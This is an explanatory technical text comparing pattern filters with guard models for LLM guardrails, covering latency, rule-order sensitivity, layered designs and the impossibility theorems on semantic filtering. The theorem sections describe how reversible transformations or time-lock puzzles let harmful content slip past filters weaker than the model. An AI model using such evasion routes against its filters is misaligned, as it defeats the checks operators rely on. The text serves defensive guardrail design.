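A *guard model* is a language model that judges whether a message is acceptable. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. It has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. It takes the operator's rules and the message as input, then produces a single token that means "allow" or "block".

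The median time was 19 to 25 milliseconds on one accelerator handling 5 to 50 requests a second. The 90th percentile was 57 to 61 milliseconds and the 99th was 77 to 104, not counting network delays. About 93% of the input is instructions that are the same for every request, so the system processes them once and reuses the result.

Yashwant and colleagues' patterns took 0.20 milliseconds to check a short resume, about a hundredth of the guard model's median time. That is about 2.6 million characters a second, in Python on an ordinary processor. A linear-time engine can be much faster. In the 2022 tests by Turoňová and colleagues, RE2 searched random text for one pattern at an average of about 360 megabytes a second.

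A single user would hardly notice the difference in speed. Yashwant and colleagues compare their filters with a language-model call that takes 9.12 seconds, and even Presidio adds only 0.41% to that time. The difference matters more at high volume. At the median times, one processor core could check about 5,000 resumes a second with patterns alone, and 74 with the fastest filter that used the name model.

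The guarantees differ in a less obvious way:

| Check | Worst-case time | Guarantee about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns on a linear-time engine | O(mn) for one search | Flags exactly the texts that match |
| Patterns on a backtracking engine | Can be exponential | The same, if the search finishes |
| Corll's linear classifier | O(n) | Same text, same result, but it may be wrong |
| Guard model with limited input and one output token | Fixed amount of arithmetic, plus any wait | None |
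| Guard model that writes out its reasoning | Depends on the length of the reasoning | None |

Some other checks, like linear-time patterns, cannot be slowed down by specially written text. Corll's classifier needs only a few table lookups per character. Uber's guard model rejects any input of more than 4,096 tokens, which affects 2.1% of its traffic and limits the amount of arithmetic that any message can require. Pal and colleagues do not prove a limit on its total time, though, and the 99th percentile exceeded their target of 100 milliseconds at 30 requests a second.

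Pattern rules are clearly more predictable than guard models. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) changed the order of the rules they gave to DynaGuard-8B, a guard model, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. When they took messages that broke a rule and removed only that rule from the list, DynaGuard changed its verdict to "safe" in just 36% of cases. In a pattern filter that blocks messages, rule order makes no difference, and a deleted rule stops causing blocks immediately.

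Letting a model reason before it answers makes it more consistent but slower. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict after reordering 89% of the time with reasoning, compared with 80% without it. Li and colleagues' guard model does most of its reasoning without writing it out, and ran about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B did with written reasoning.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

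Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions, no filter that judges what a text means can be reliable in general. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues first published them in the preprint *LLM Censorship* (2023). In *Position* (2024), they call this *semantic* filtering and distinguish it from *syntactic* filtering, which judges a text's form. Pattern rules are a form of syntactic filtering.

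Rice's theorem (1953) shows that if some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others do not, no algorithm can always tell from a program's code whether that program does. No filter can therefore correctly decide, for every program a model might write, whether it is malware. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but judging what a program will do is hard in practice too.

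Their other theorem applies even if answers have a maximum length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer if the user asks.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, while the filter does not know which one the user chose.
- If an answer is forbidden, so is any transformed version that the user can turn back into it.

By the theorem, a filter on the model's output must then permit everything or forbid everything. Suppose it permits answer A and forbids answer B. Some reversible transformation turns B into A. If the user asked for that transformation, A is a disguised copy of B, and the filter should have forbidden it.

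This standard is very strict, since it forbids a harmless answer because it *could* have a hidden meaning for someone. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that existing models may not be able to perform every transformation, and that attackers usually do not know which answers the filter permits. The theorem also does not apply in this form to a filter that sees the user's request together with the answer.

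Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, consider filters that are weaker than the model they protect. Their main theorem relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a chosen amount of computation to solve, and on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that both exist, but nobody has proved it.

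Under these assumptions, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof uses a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the model t steps and the filter t^ε steps, for a fixed ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/2, if the model takes a trillion steps, the filter takes a million.

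A second theorem covers output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. It concerns harm from long-term consequences, which may take far more computation to assess than either the model or the filter can perform. The theorem does not apply to checking whether a reply contains a social security number.

The main theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that today's models behave this way. In an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that an outside body imposing a filter needs it to work for every model, and that attacks on cryptographic systems have often begun as artificial examples. The theorem is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every harmful prompt, though it can't be used to estimate how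 many a particular filter will miss.

A linear-time pattern filter guarantees only that it finds texts of a certain form, and none of these results weakens that guarantee. Ball and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that harmless prompts are varied. If a field may contain only a date, for example, a pattern can enforce that completely. Glukhov and colleagues discuss a similar approach, in which the operator approves every possible input and output in advance, but note that this makes the model much less useful.

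### Combining patterns with other checks

Patterns are a good choice when the format defines what the filter should catch, as with keys, account numbers and internal project codes. Reviewers can read and test the rules, and an operator can add a new key format within minutes, without training data. Bifrost recommends its custom patterns for known identifiers and warns that its ready-made ones will make mistakes with foreign phone numbers and numbers without the usual punctuation. Corll adds that the first check should not be a model that follows instructions, because the text it checks might influence it.

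A layered guardrail can use these strengths by running the checks in this order:

1. Reject messages that are too long.
2. Run patterns for fixed formats on a linear-time engine, and mask or block what they find.
3. Run a trained model for names and other personal data without a fixed format.
4. Run a classifier or guard model for attacks and forbidden topics.

Running the patterns early keeps account numbers out of the later checks, which may send text to another company or store it in logs. Yashwant and colleagues replace each value with a numbered label, such as PERSON_1 or PHONE_NUMBER_2, so the language model can still tell two people apart. Their filters collect the matches from the patterns and the name model before replacing anything. If two matches overlap, they keep the one that starts first, or the longer one if both start at the same place.

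Patterns only slightly reduce the number of messages that a guard model has to check. If 1% of messages are attacks and the patterns catch 14.1% of those, as Corll's did, they remove only about 14 messages in every 10,000. The guard model still has to check the rest, because a message that matches no pattern may still be an attack.

A lightweight classifier can save more computation if the operator lets it clear messages without a guard-model check. At Corll's rates, the linear classifier would flag about 12% of the same traffic, and the guard model would check only those messages. But 4% of the attacks would never reach the guard model, which would also miss some of the attacks it checked.

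If either of two checks can block a message alone, the combined filter has the false alarms of both. Adding Rai's patterns to Rai's model in this way could raise recall by at most 0.6 percentage points, from 99.4%, but would raise the false-positive rate from 2.6% to at least 12.9%. Broad patterns for prompt injection are therefore better used to select messages for closer checking than to block them, though a narrow pattern with almost no false alarms can block by itself.

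Uber's results give another reason not to rely on lists of forbidden things. Pal and colleagues found that their guard model wrongly allowed 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked when it had a list of what the agent was meant to do, but 49% when it had only a list of forbidden requests. Most of that 49% were harmless requests outside the agent's job. Most pattern filters are also lists of forbidden things, and an operator cannot write a pattern for every irrelevant question.

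Pal and colleagues also considered using a fast comparison with known examples to decide clear cases and the guard model to decide the rest. This design was accurate, but they chose to run the guard model on every message because the combined system was harder to maintain.
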